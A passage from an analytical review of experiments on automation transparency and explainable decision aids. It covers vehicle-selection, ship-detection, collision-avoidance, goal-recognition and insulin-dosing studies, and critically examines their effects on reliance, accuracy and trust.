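The examples in the 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues imply that each vehicle gets the weight of every capability on which it is ahead, and that the vehicle with the larger total is better. The size of each lead doesn't matter, although it would in a weighted sum of scores.

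| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (minutes) | 45% | 30 | 24, plus 14 for a storm on its path |
| Discoverability | 45% | 50 | 60 |
| Fuel | 10% | 20 | 15 |

With the storm, vehicle 2 takes 38 minutes. Vehicle 1 is then ahead on time and discoverability, which together make up 90% of the weight. If the aid leaves out the storm, it puts vehicle 2 ahead on time and fuel, which make up 55%, and recommends the wrong vehicle. If it includes the storm but adds 10 minutes instead of 14, vehicle 2 is still slower and the recommendation is still right. The researchers included some harmless errors like this so that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

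Participants learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right. This feedback probably helped them learn how much to rely on the aid, but few real operators get feedback so promptly.

### Scores, labels and adjustments

The experiments compare displays that the researchers call low, medium and high transparency. The displays' contents vary slightly between studies, but the 2023 and 2024 versions follow this pattern.

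| Content of the display | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table rows sized by each capability's weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Better" or "poorer" label for each vehicle on each capability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bars with the aid's final scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symbols for the factors the aid considered, with the amounts it added or subtracted | No | No | Yes |

The sized rows and the bars are value-based because they show weights and factor scores. The labels describe in words how the scores compare. Together with the weights, they come close to a stated reason, such as "vehicle 2 is faster, and speed counts for 45%". The symbols and adjustments are logic-based because they show the steps from a fact (a storm on the path) to a score. MYCIN's rule trace did much the same, but in sentences instead of pictures and numbers. None of these displays gives an overall score for a vehicle.

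Low and high transparency therefore differ in both formats, so comparing medium with high comes closer to isolating the effect of the steps.

Suppose the aid misses the storm in the invented mission. A participant with the low display sees only the aid's choice and has to work out the scores from the map. The medium display shows a bar of 24 minutes for vehicle 2, so she must add the storm's 14 minutes herself to find the error. With the high display, she can notice that the storm on the map has no symbol above the bar. This display faithfully reproduces the aid's mistakes, so she will catch them only if she compares it with the map.

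### Reasoning crossed with confidence

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested the low and high displays with 131 students. Each student completed 100 missions with each display and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

For 67 of the students, the aid also labeled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, since 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right in each block of 100 missions. The other 64 students saw no confidence labels.

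| | Low display, no confidence | High display, no confidence | Low display, with confidence | High display, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

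The high display raised the hit rate by about five percentage points and sped up correct decisions by about a second (both p < 0.001). Participants also reported less workload and more trust with it. For an aid that is right 75% of the time, these rates give about 82.5% correct decisions with the low display and 86.5% with the high one. Participants had averaged about 83% in 20 practice missions without the aid. The low display may therefore have saved them time without noticeably improving their choices, although the comparison is rough because they were still learning the task during practice.

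All of the improvement came from accepting correct advice more often. Participants still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, although the high display showed the error behind every one of them. Their faster decisions suggest that they may have read the scores from the aid's graph instead of calculating them from the map, which saved time but meant adopting the aid's mistakes.

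Tatasciore and colleagues report this pattern as both better sensitivity and more bias towards agreeing. The two measures, from signal detection theory, are

d′ = z(H) − z(1 − R)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(1 − R)]

where H is the hit rate, R is the correct rejection rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the person separates right advice from wrong advice better, and a lower c means that she is readier to agree. If H rises while R stays the same, d′ must rise and c must fall. The high display's benefit to sensitivity (from 1.81 to 2.15) and its increase in bias (from −0.25 to −0.39) therefore largely describe the same change, which is that people accepted more of the right advice.

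Confidence labels made no significant difference to any overall measure, but a comparison within the group that had them shows that participants did use them.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.47 | 4.18 |
| Correct decisions, calculated from the two rates | 82% | 88% |
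| Correct decisions if the person accepted everything | 60% | 90% |

When the aid's confidence was lower, participants took longer and rejected more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. The labels changed how readily people agreed, but sensitivity, their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, did not differ significantly between the two kinds of mission. Each label appeared in half of the missions, so the opposite shifts in agreement roughly cancelled out.

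The last two rows suggest that participants did not get the full benefit of the labels. Their own judgement raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points when recommendations were labelled somewhat confident. When the label was highly confident, they did slightly worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. Accepting those recommendations at once would have saved most of ten seconds each time without lowering average accuracy. But it would also have meant accepting all five wrong recommendations in every fifty, which makes sense only if choosing a wrong vehicle does no more harm than rejecting a right one.

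Tatasciore and colleagues had expected low confidence to prompt people to study the reasons more closely, but they found no such effect. On somewhat confident missions, the correct rejection rate was 75% with the high display and 74% with the low one. This may be because the researchers assigned the labels to missions at random, within the fixed proportions of right and wrong advice. A "somewhat confident" label therefore did not indicate a close decision or a doubtful factor, and nothing in the graphs could explain it.

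Confidence labels may help more when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who received updated confidence information were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low, so rejecting all low-confidence advice was a good strategy. If low-confidence advice were right 60% of the time, the same strategy would reject more right advice than wrong.

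### Confidence in the advice and the value of an option

Like the landing percentage in the NASA studies, a confidence label gives the operator one figure or phrase that is quick to read but doesn't identify what to check. Both also changed how people divided their effort. Pilots explored more alternatives when the chance of landing was low, and the students spent longer on missions when the aid was less confident.

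The landing percentage is the chance of landing with a given option, while confidence is the chance that the aid has picked the best option. For example, the aid could have 95% confidence that a runway with a 55% chance of landing is the best available.

The successful "reasoning" display in the 2024 experiment contained the weights and factor scores, which are value-based, as well as the adjustments, so the experiment does not show that logic works better than value. Some participants saw the fuller reasons without a summary cue, a comparison that the NASA studies lacked. Their hit rate still rose from 85% to 91%.

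A confidence label also cannot account for a storm that the aid has missed. The experiment could not show this weakness because its labels were accurate by design. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that people's use of confidence becomes a problem when the aid has missed or lacks relevant information. A display of the factors at least gives the operator a chance to notice that the storm is missing from it.

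### More and less reliable aids

In the 2023 study, Gegoff and colleagues varied how reliable the aid was. Each of the 193 participants completed 120 missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable throughout, and with either the medium or the high display. The researchers told participants that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", without giving the percentage.

A mission counted as reliable only if both the recommendation and the information behind it were correct. Some errors in the information still left the recommendation correct, so the aid recommended the right vehicle at a higher rate than the reliability percentages. These percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the 75% in the 2024 experiment.

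Participants with the medium display had a clearly lower hit rate when the aid was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference for those with the high display. Overall, the hit rate was 94% with the high display and 88% with the medium one. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that fuller explanations protect against under-reliance because people can judge each recommendation by its contents instead of by the aid's record.

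This conclusion is less certain because their definition of a hit also required people to judge the aid's information correctly. The medium display made that judgement harder by leaving out the adjustments. Some of the missing hits may therefore come from people who followed the right advice but didn't notice a harmless error. These people would have failed to check the aid's work, but they would not have under-relied on it.

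The high display gave no comparable protection against over-reliance. People who had it correctly rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the reasons less carefully when the aid was usually right. The evidence for the drop is modest. The reported p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The 65% is also based on at most 12 wrong recommendations per person. With the more reliable aid, people with the medium display did about as well as those with the high display, correctly rejecting 67%.

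The high display again saved time, reducing the average for correct decisions from 18.0 seconds to 13.5. It also lowered workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. The display did not change trust, which depended on the aid's reliability. Trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

People might read reasons more carefully when they ask for them than when the reasons are always on the screen. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two experiments with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Each participant completed 50 missions with the low-transparency display, 50 with the high-transparency display and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

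In the first experiment, 73 students reviewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then saw the advice. When they could choose the display, they had to do so before the advice appeared. They chose the high display on 39% of missions, although it took no extra time to load. Twelve students never chose it and four always did. They chose it for missions they found harder, with an average difficulty rating of 5.54 out of 10, compared with 3.86 for the others. Losing more bonus money for a wrong decision did not significantly affect their choice.

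Hit rates were 92% with the high display, 91% when participants could choose, and 88% with the low display. Correct rejection rates, sensitivity and decision time did not differ significantly. Participants reported more workload after the block in which they had to choose.

The second experiment, with 88 other students, removed the review period and the bonus risk. Participants could now see the advice first and ask for the high display at any point during the mission. They asked for it on 43% of missions. Hit rates were again higher with the high display or a choice than with the low display, and correct rejections again did not differ significantly. Participants decided faster with the high display than with the low one, but having a choice did not make them significantly faster than either. The extra workload found in the first experiment did not reappear.

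Choosing the display therefore brought no advantage over always having the high one. Participants seem to have asked for reasons when a mission looked hard, not necessarily when the advice looked wrong. Difficulty would be a good guide to errors only if the aid failed mainly on hard missions. The choice might matter more on a cluttered screen, since these displays gave participants little reason to hide anything.

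The two experiments also did not reproduce a significant overall gain in sensitivity from the high display. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the first experiment's review period, or its mixing of the two displays within one block, weakened the effect. When they pooled these results with those of their earlier vehicle experiments, the high display did improve sensitivity, by increasing hits but not correct rejections.

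### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that if explanations seldom help people reject wrong advice, the recommendation itself is part of the problem. He imagines two friends. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Most explained decision aids resemble Bluster, and Miller wants more of them to resemble Prudence.

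He argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option and takes away their control over which options to examine. In his view, an explanation makes the problem worse, because it gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others. A person who disagrees learns why the aid recommended its answer but gets no help in developing her own.

Miller illustrates the alternative with an aid for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can look at the other conditions in the same way, and she makes the diagnosis herself.

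He bases part of his case on research into expert decisions, including a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an answer early and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people the evidence against an option. It supports withholding a recommendation less strongly, because a doctor could also start with an aid's suggestion and test it in the same way.

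Miller limits the proposal to fairly infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. He also concedes that Prudence makes people do more work and that they may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea to a direct test. Online participants judged from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. The aid calculated a weight of evidence for each feature:

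woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here *h* is a price range and *x* is a feature of the house. If 60% of high-priced houses and 30% of other houses have a fireplace, then a fireplace is evidence for a high price, with a weight of log 2, or about 0.69. A negative weight would be evidence against a high price.

One group saw the aid's prediction with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for all three price ranges and no prediction, as Miller proposes. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. It also relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but was slightly more likely to go against correct ones.

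These results support Miller, with two reservations. First, participants who never see a prediction will naturally match it less often, whether it is right or wrong, so some of the change in both kinds of reliance comes from hiding the prediction. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence. Second, participants could work out the hidden prediction from the display. The three price ranges were equally common in the data, so the aid's prediction was the range with the largest total weight of evidence. The display was effectively a value-based explanation that left out the prediction.

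The vehicle task provides a test by researchers outside Miller's group. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students either no extra information, bars showing the final scores, or bars showing both the final scores and the adjustments. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. The graphs contained the same kinds of error with or without a recommendation.

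| Correct choices | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | about 83% | about 85% |
| Extra information | 86% | 91% |

*The figures in the top row are estimates worked out from the published group averages, and could be off by two or three points.*

Across the three information groups, participants chose correctly on an average of 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without (p < 0.001). They also made correct decisions faster with a recommendation (16.1 seconds, versus 17.4 without). Withholding the recommendation made choices worse, whereas Miller's argument implies that it would improve them on this task.

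Extra information produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy only when participants also had a recommendation. It may still help without one. The estimates suggest a smaller gain in that case, and the test of whether the benefit depended on having a recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28).

The study slightly supports Miller's claim that people examine evidence more closely when they have no answer to follow. Participants correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and participants had to make this judgement after every mission, which probably encouraged everyone to check. On missions without a recommendation, participants who had extra information reported a higher workload than those who didn't.

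Correct decisions took longer with the extra information, averaging 17.8 seconds against 14.2 without it. Participants were quicker with the fuller graphs than with the simpler ones (15.7 seconds against 19.9), rated their workload lower with them (52.9 against 59.3) and trusted them more. The fuller graphs showed how the aid reached each score, which apparently saved participants from working it out themselves.

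The recommendation probably helped because it worked as a second opinion. In practice missions, participants chose correctly 86% of the time on their own, slightly more often than the aid did. A person and an aid with similar accuracy but different mistakes can do better together than either can alone, if the person can sometimes tell which of them is wrong.

The task also differs from the decisions Miller has in mind. The students chose between two vehicles in dozens of similar missions in a row, and a formula determined the correct choice. They had no expertise or information that the aid lacked. A doctor choosing among seven diagnoses has more to lose by settling on one too early, and more knowledge of her own to contribute. The graphs did compare both vehicles on every capability, so the students saw evidence for and against each, but they could not propose an option and ask for feedback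 on it.

These experiments fit Miller's worry about wrong advice better than they fit his remedy. In the 2024 experiment, a much fuller explanation raised the correct rejection rate only from 72% to 73%, and in 2025, Gegoff and colleagues again found that extra information made people more willing to agree with recommendations. A more direct test of the remedy would compare people's choices with and without the recommendation, using only missions where the aid's calculations favour the wrong vehicle. The published averages combine those missions with the much larger number on which the aid was right, where a recommendation is bound to help.

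Miller also lists a design that would keep the second opinion, in which the operator explores the options and chooses first, and the aid intervenes only if its assessment differs enough from that choice. In the vehicle task, people would form their own view on every mission, and the aid would still alert them to many of their mistakes. The design's success would depend on whether they could recognise when the aid was wrong, such as when it had not accounted for the storm.

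## Detecting hostile intent with an explained aid

In the vehicle task, everything a participant needed to check the aid stayed on one screen while she decided. Watching ships on a radar display is harder because the evidence consists of movements that are over by the time the operator compares them. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested an explained aid on a simplified version of this job.

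### One hostile ship among six

Participants steered their own ship one step at a time, and six other ships moved whenever they did. Five of these ignored the participant, with three heading for fixed points and two patrolling in a rectangle. The sixth was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. To find it, participants had to change direction and watch which ship responded. About a quarter of each ship's moves were random, so a single response was weak evidence. After 5 to 35 moves, participants named the hostile ship and its behaviour, with an 8% chance of getting both right by guessing.

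For each ship, the aid counted the moves that fitted hunting and the moves that fitted shadowing. From the sixth move, it turned the ship with the highest count yellow. It was 87% accurate overall. Patton and colleagues analysed data from 126 people, about half of whom saw only the highlight. The others also saw a sentence giving the reason, for example that ship 2 had been shadowing them on 13 of their last 15 moves.

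This sentence belongs to both formats because it gives a reason in words and includes a figure. The explanation is faithful because that figure is the score the aid used to rank the ships. But participants saw no score for the other ships, so they could not tell whether the runner-up had 12 matching moves or five. The count is also not enough to justify the word "shadowing". If a participant happened to steer alongside a patrolling ship, its moves would match hers and the sentence would look the same as for a real pursuer. She could check by turning to see whether the ship followed, but nothing on the screen prompted her to.

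Everyone completed eight trials without the aid, 16 with it, and two more without it.

| | Highlight only | Highlight and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Agreement with the aid | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement when the aid was wrong | 68% | 74% |
| Moves before answering | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Correct answers after the aid was withdrawn | 39% | 50% |

Only the difference in trust was significant. With the aid, participants correctly named both the ship and the behaviour in 75% of trials, about 25 percentage points more than without it. The explanation did not significantly change this figure.

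Across both groups, the ship participants followed the aid in 71% of the trials where it was wrong. People in the vehicle task followed wrong advice far less often, but they could usually choose correctly on their own. The ship participants were right only about half the time without help, so they had much less basis for rejecting the aid's answer. The difference between the groups (68% and 74%) is too uncertain to interpret, because each person saw only about two wrong recommendations and the reported statistics imply that some saw none.

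Participants' agreement with the aid averaged 87%, the same as the aid's reliability. Out of every 100 recommendations, they accepted about nine of the 13 wrong ones and rejected about nine of the 87 right ones. These two counts are equal whenever agreement equals reliability, however badly people tell good advice from bad, so the match is not evidence of good calibration. Patton and colleagues treat 87% as the calibrated level of reliance, but participants would have found the hostile ship more often by accepting every recommendation.

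### Why the explanation changed so little

People apparently read the explanation at least once. They took 2.3 seconds on the move when it first appeared, up from 1.7 seconds on the move before, and the other group showed no such delay.

Patton and colleagues suggest that participants could already see what the sentence described. Once they had picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the explanation. This explains well why the sentence didn't improve their naming of the behaviour, but not why they failed to reject wrong advice. The count might have helped them there, since 8 matching moves out of 15 should inspire less confidence than 13.

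Patton and colleagues also propose that remembering the movements of six ships left participants too little attention for the text, or that looking repeatedly below the map was not worth the effort. Both are plausible, but the experiment varied neither the number of ships nor the position of the text.

If the explanation also taught people what shadowing looks like, those who saw it should have done better after the aid was removed. The explanation group did do better on those final unaided trials (50% against 39%), but with only two trials per person, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Participants overall did worse than in their first unaided trials, so there is little sign that working with the aid trained them.

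### Rules of the road and a confidence score

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two other kinds of explanation on a navigation task without an enemy. Psychology students had to avoid a collision by turning left or right, with advice from an aid called Caskade. The rules of the road at sea required them to turn right and pass behind the other ship. The aid scored each option by adding three equally weighted penalties, for passing too close, leaving the original course and breaking the rules, and recommended the turn with the lower total. Students knew the three factors but not the formula.

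In the first experiment, all 72 students learned beforehand that the aid accounted for the rules. Pharmer and colleagues compared them with participants in a 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues, whose aid had ignored the rules. Students accepted 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, against 48% in the earlier study. This makes sense because a student who knows that the aid accounted for the rule can treat a left turn as a deliberate exception rather than an oversight. NASA's pilots similarly needed to know whether the planner had accounted for hospitals.

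However, the aid's calculation and the students' scoring system had changed along with the instructions, so the comparison cannot show that the explanation caused the increase. Pharmer and colleagues are also inconsistent about safety. In presenting the first experiment, they report wider passing distances than in 2020, but in their general discussion they conclude that performance had not improved.

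The second experiment had a proper control group. All 56 students received the instructions, and half also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

| Difficulty of the problem | Trials | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |

The confidence scores had no significant effect on anything Pharmer and colleagues measured. Students who saw the scores followed 75% of recommendations, compared with 72% for those who did not, and accepted 61% of wrong recommendations, compared with 51%. Their trust was slightly lower (7.24 out of 10, compared with 8.10).

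The scores were a weak test of the effect such numbers can have. They rose with the aid's accuracy, but a student who saw 67% on one problem and 77% on another had no reason to guess that the aid was right about six times in ten on the first kind and always right on the second. People did respond to the labels in the vehicle experiment, which meant 60% and 90%. Students could also judge difficulty for themselves. Averaged over both groups, they followed 81% of recommendations on easy problems, 73% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, so the number may have added little to what they had seen on the map or learned from the feedback.

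When students followed the advice that counted as wrong, they passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, compared with about 21 when they rejected it. The advice was wrong according to the combined score, but judging by distance alone, students seem to have been safer following it. Accepting it is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance.

Differences in students' stated trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how often they followed the aid in the first experiment, and only 35% to 45% in the second.

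### Large average benefits and weak single results

These results look odd compared with those of *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), which pooled the results of separate experiments to estimate average effects. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives the meta-analysis's effect sizes. Effect sizes for comparisons of this kind are normally measured in standard deviations.

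| Effect of adding or increasing transparency | Overall | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

An effect of 0.8 is large by the usual conventions. The figure for errors needs some caution, because Pharmer and colleagues call the accuracy benefit in the same meta-analysis large in one passage and small to medium in another.

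In the hostile-ship study, the corresponding effects were 0.37 for trust, 0.18 for agreement and 0.13 for accuracy. With 126 people, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy effect is roughly 0.35, so a true benefit much above 0.5 would be hard to reconcile with the data. The explanation probably helped less in this task than in the average experiment that Sargent and colleagues pooled, since chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

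Van de Merwe and colleagues found a general benefit but also reported variation in the data. According to Patton and colleagues, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft concluded in a 2020 review that showing only an aid's plan generally did not improve performance, but explaining its reasoning improved it more consistently. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. Because the studies were few and varied, this is not good evidence that there is no benefit.

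The evidence on trust does not favour either format. In her 2017 review, Bhaskara describes one experiment in which trust rose only when operators received information about uncertainty, and another in which the agent's reasons raised trust but information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

The studies disagree partly because their comparison groups lacked different information. Sargent and colleagues counted several things as transparency, including confidence ratings, instructions about the algorithm, and the raw data behind the advice. Raw data can improve an operator's decision by giving her new facts about the situation, even if she learns nothing about how the aid produced its advice. In the hostile-ship study, both groups watched the same ships and saw the same highlight, so the explanation added only a label and a count. The vehicle experiments showed clearer benefits partly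 because people with the less detailed display had to calculate scores that the fuller display provided.

It also matters whether people can check the explanation. A participant in the vehicle task could compare the storm on the map with the missing symbol in the aid's graph. To check "13 out of the last 15 moves", a participant would have had to remember where two ships had been over fifteen steps. Participants could not check a confidence score of 67%. Drawing each ship's recent track on the screen beside the count could test whether being able to check the explanation makes a difference. Patton and colleagues had previously found that such trails help people detect hostile ships.

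Task difficulty is a less certain explanation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants in the vehicle task had 25 or 12 seconds to decide. They used the aid less accurately when they had less time, but the fuller display still improved their accuracy overall. Time pressure therefore doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of an explanation. A heavy memory load might, particularly if the explanation refers to things people have to remember.

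The reliability of the aid may matter too. In two experiments, Short asked 371 people to decide whether to close a school because of snow, using forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable. There was a trend toward a larger benefit from seeing the raw data when the forecasts were less reliable. An aid that is right 87% of the time makes few errors that an explanation could reveal.

The meta-analysis gives a reason not to expect much help with those errors. Transparency reduced mistakes less than half as much when the automation failed as in routine use, and it increased dependence more. The vehicle experiments had a similar pattern, since most of the improvement came from people accepting correct advice.

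### Weighing evidence between rival destinations

An explanation can also say what a ship would have done if the aid were wrong about it. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, built such explanations for programs that infer where someone is going from the route so far. Le and colleagues had used weight of evidence to compare a house-price range with everything outside it. Here it compares two specific goals:

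woe(h/h′ : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

where *e* is an observed move, *h* is the predicted goal and *h′* is a rival. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities after the move.

In an example from Alshehri and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid toward one of three goals. Over three moves, the predicted goal's probability rises from 0.36 to 0.38 to 0.40, while a rival goal's falls from 0.27 to 0.23 to 0.20. The moves have weights of 0.28, 0.51 and 0.69. To answer "why this goal?", the program cites the move with the highest weight. To answer "why not the other goal?", it cites the move with the lowest weight and adds the counterfactual step the agent would have taken there if it had been heading for the rival goal.

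These weights are running totals, because the goals are equally likely only before the first informative move. The individual contributions are about 0.28, 0.23 and 0.18, so the earliest move did the most to distinguish the two goals, although the program gives it the lowest weight. The "why" answer therefore tends to cite the latest move in a consistent run, even when an earlier one was more informative. The "why not" answer identifies the point where the routes diverged, which is easier to see on a map and probably more useful.

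Alshehri and colleagues tested the explanations with 280 online participants, who looked at tracks of vessels that might be fishing illegally. In each of eight scenarios, participants rated how likely the vessel was to be heading for each of three ports and judged whether the Coast Guard should intercept it. One group had no aid, and another saw only the aid's predictions. The third group also saw the most important evidence for each prediction, and the fourth saw both the evidence and the counterfactuals.

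The calculation behind these explanations is value-based, but participants read the evidence as sentences and did not see the weights. Their comments show that the predictions themselves included probabilities. Adding evidence to the predictions therefore resembles NASA's adding reasons to a percentage, except that some of this aid's predictions were wrong.

The researchers scored the port ratings with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a person gives each port and the true value, which is 1 for the right port and 0 for the others. Someone who gives the right port 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

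People who saw only the aid's predictions did worse than people with no aid (p = 0.002). Those who also saw the evidence and counterfactuals did much better than those who saw predictions alone (p < 0.001), but their advantage over people with no aid was not significant (p = 0.1). For this decision, there is strong evidence that the full explanation offset the harm from unexplained predictions, but weaker evidence that the explained aid was better than no aid.

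Evidence without counterfactuals increased over-reliance compared with the predictions alone (p = 0.02). Adding counterfactuals to the evidence reduced both over-reliance (p = 0.03) and under-reliance (p < 0.001). This is some of the better evidence that reasons can make wrong advice more persuasive, and that the content of the reasons matters. A participant who reads that the vessel would have turned north for another port can check that against the track.

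However, the measures are less precise than their names suggest. Alshehri and colleagues' formula counts any wrong answer as over-reliance if the aid was also wrong, even if the participant rejected the aid's port and chose a different wrong one. They also report no significant difference in over-reliance between the counterfactual group and the group with predictions alone, so the counterfactuals offset the over-reliance that the evidence had introduced.

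People who were given counterfactuals rated the aid higher on all four trust questions than people who saw only predictions, whereas evidence alone made no significant difference. Both explanation groups took longer to decide than the groups without explanations.

None of this carried over to the Coast Guard decision, where the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants had to combine several uncertain signs, such as a route around a surveillance area and a lost signal that might only have been caused by bad weather. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that checking the aid's output may have taken more effort than it saved. At least one participant in the counterfactual group did check the output. The aid gave a 100% probability that a vessel had entered a prohibited area, and the participant rejected this because the vessel had been avoiding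 the area.

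## Rules, examples and factor weights in advice from dosing aids and classifiers

In the NASA studies, pilots who saw reasons always saw a percentage too, so the studies could not isolate the effect of reasons alone. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with medical advice that included no percentage. Healthy people imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. An aid advised a dose higher or lower than usual. One group saw a rule that explained the advice, another saw past examples, and a third saw the advice alone.

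In the researchers' sample rule, the aid advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. The examples make the same contrast by citing two earlier days, a similarly cold one when a lower dose proved correct and a hot one when a normal dose did. The rule is a logic-based explanation. Examples don't fit neatly into either the value-based or the logic-based format, because they give no score and no reason, and the reader has to infer the rule from the cases.

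### Insulin advice with a rule, examples or nothing

In the first experiment, 45 people saw the aid's advice for 18 situations, each described by three factors such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and temperature. They then predicted its advice for 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. The second experiment tested how 45 other people used the advice when some of it was wrong.

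| | Rule, compared with no explanation | Examples, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.80) |
| Predicting the aid's advice | No significant difference between the groups (p = 0.26) | As for the rule |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.28) |
| Following the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
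| Correct decisions | No significant difference between the groups (p = 0.19) | As for the rule |

People who saw rules learned which factor mattered, but not well enough to predict the aid's advice in a new case. People without explanations already named the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing, so many of the situations were probably easy to work out. Those who saw rules also felt that they understood the aid better, but self-rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007).

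For the second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave the aid some faulty cut-offs, so its advice was right two thirds of the time. For example, the correct rule called for a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the aid used 31, so it could give wrong advice at 28 degrees. Participants practised on 18 situations with feedback, six of them with wrong advice, and then made 30 decisions without feedback.

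When the aid was wrong, the rule on the screen stated the faulty cut-off, but participants had to know the correct cut-off to recognise the mistake. The aid had three faulty cut-offs, and participants could learn the correct ones only from the six practice situations in which the aid was wrong.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation seem to persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. They measured how often people followed the advice, right or wrong, so this conclusion needs one more step. With two possible doses and two thirds of the advice right,

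share of wrong advice accepted = ½ + 3/2 × (share of all advice followed − share of decisions correct).

Over-reliance therefore rose only if people's agreement rose more than their accuracy. Agreement rose significantly, while the gains in accuracy were small and could be due to chance, so over-reliance probably did rise. With 15 people in each group, it is hard to say by how much, and a moderate benefit to accuracy can't be ruled out.

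The researchers attribute the lack of a clear benefit to the explanations, which each covered a single decision and left out the underlying rationale. Participants said they found it hard to apply an explanation to a new situation, and several wanted to know why a rule held. Clancey's students had the same complaint about MYCIN's rules.

This reason accounts well for the first experiment, in which people had to generalise, but less well for the second. Knowing why warm weather affects the dose would hardly tell laypeople whether the cut-off should be 26 degrees or 31. They needed evidence about which cut-off worked, and neither the rules nor the examples supplied it.

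### Factor contributions for models that have no weights

A programmer can copy the insulin aid's rules from its code. Many newer aids are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones into categories. They have no short list of rules or weights to display. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

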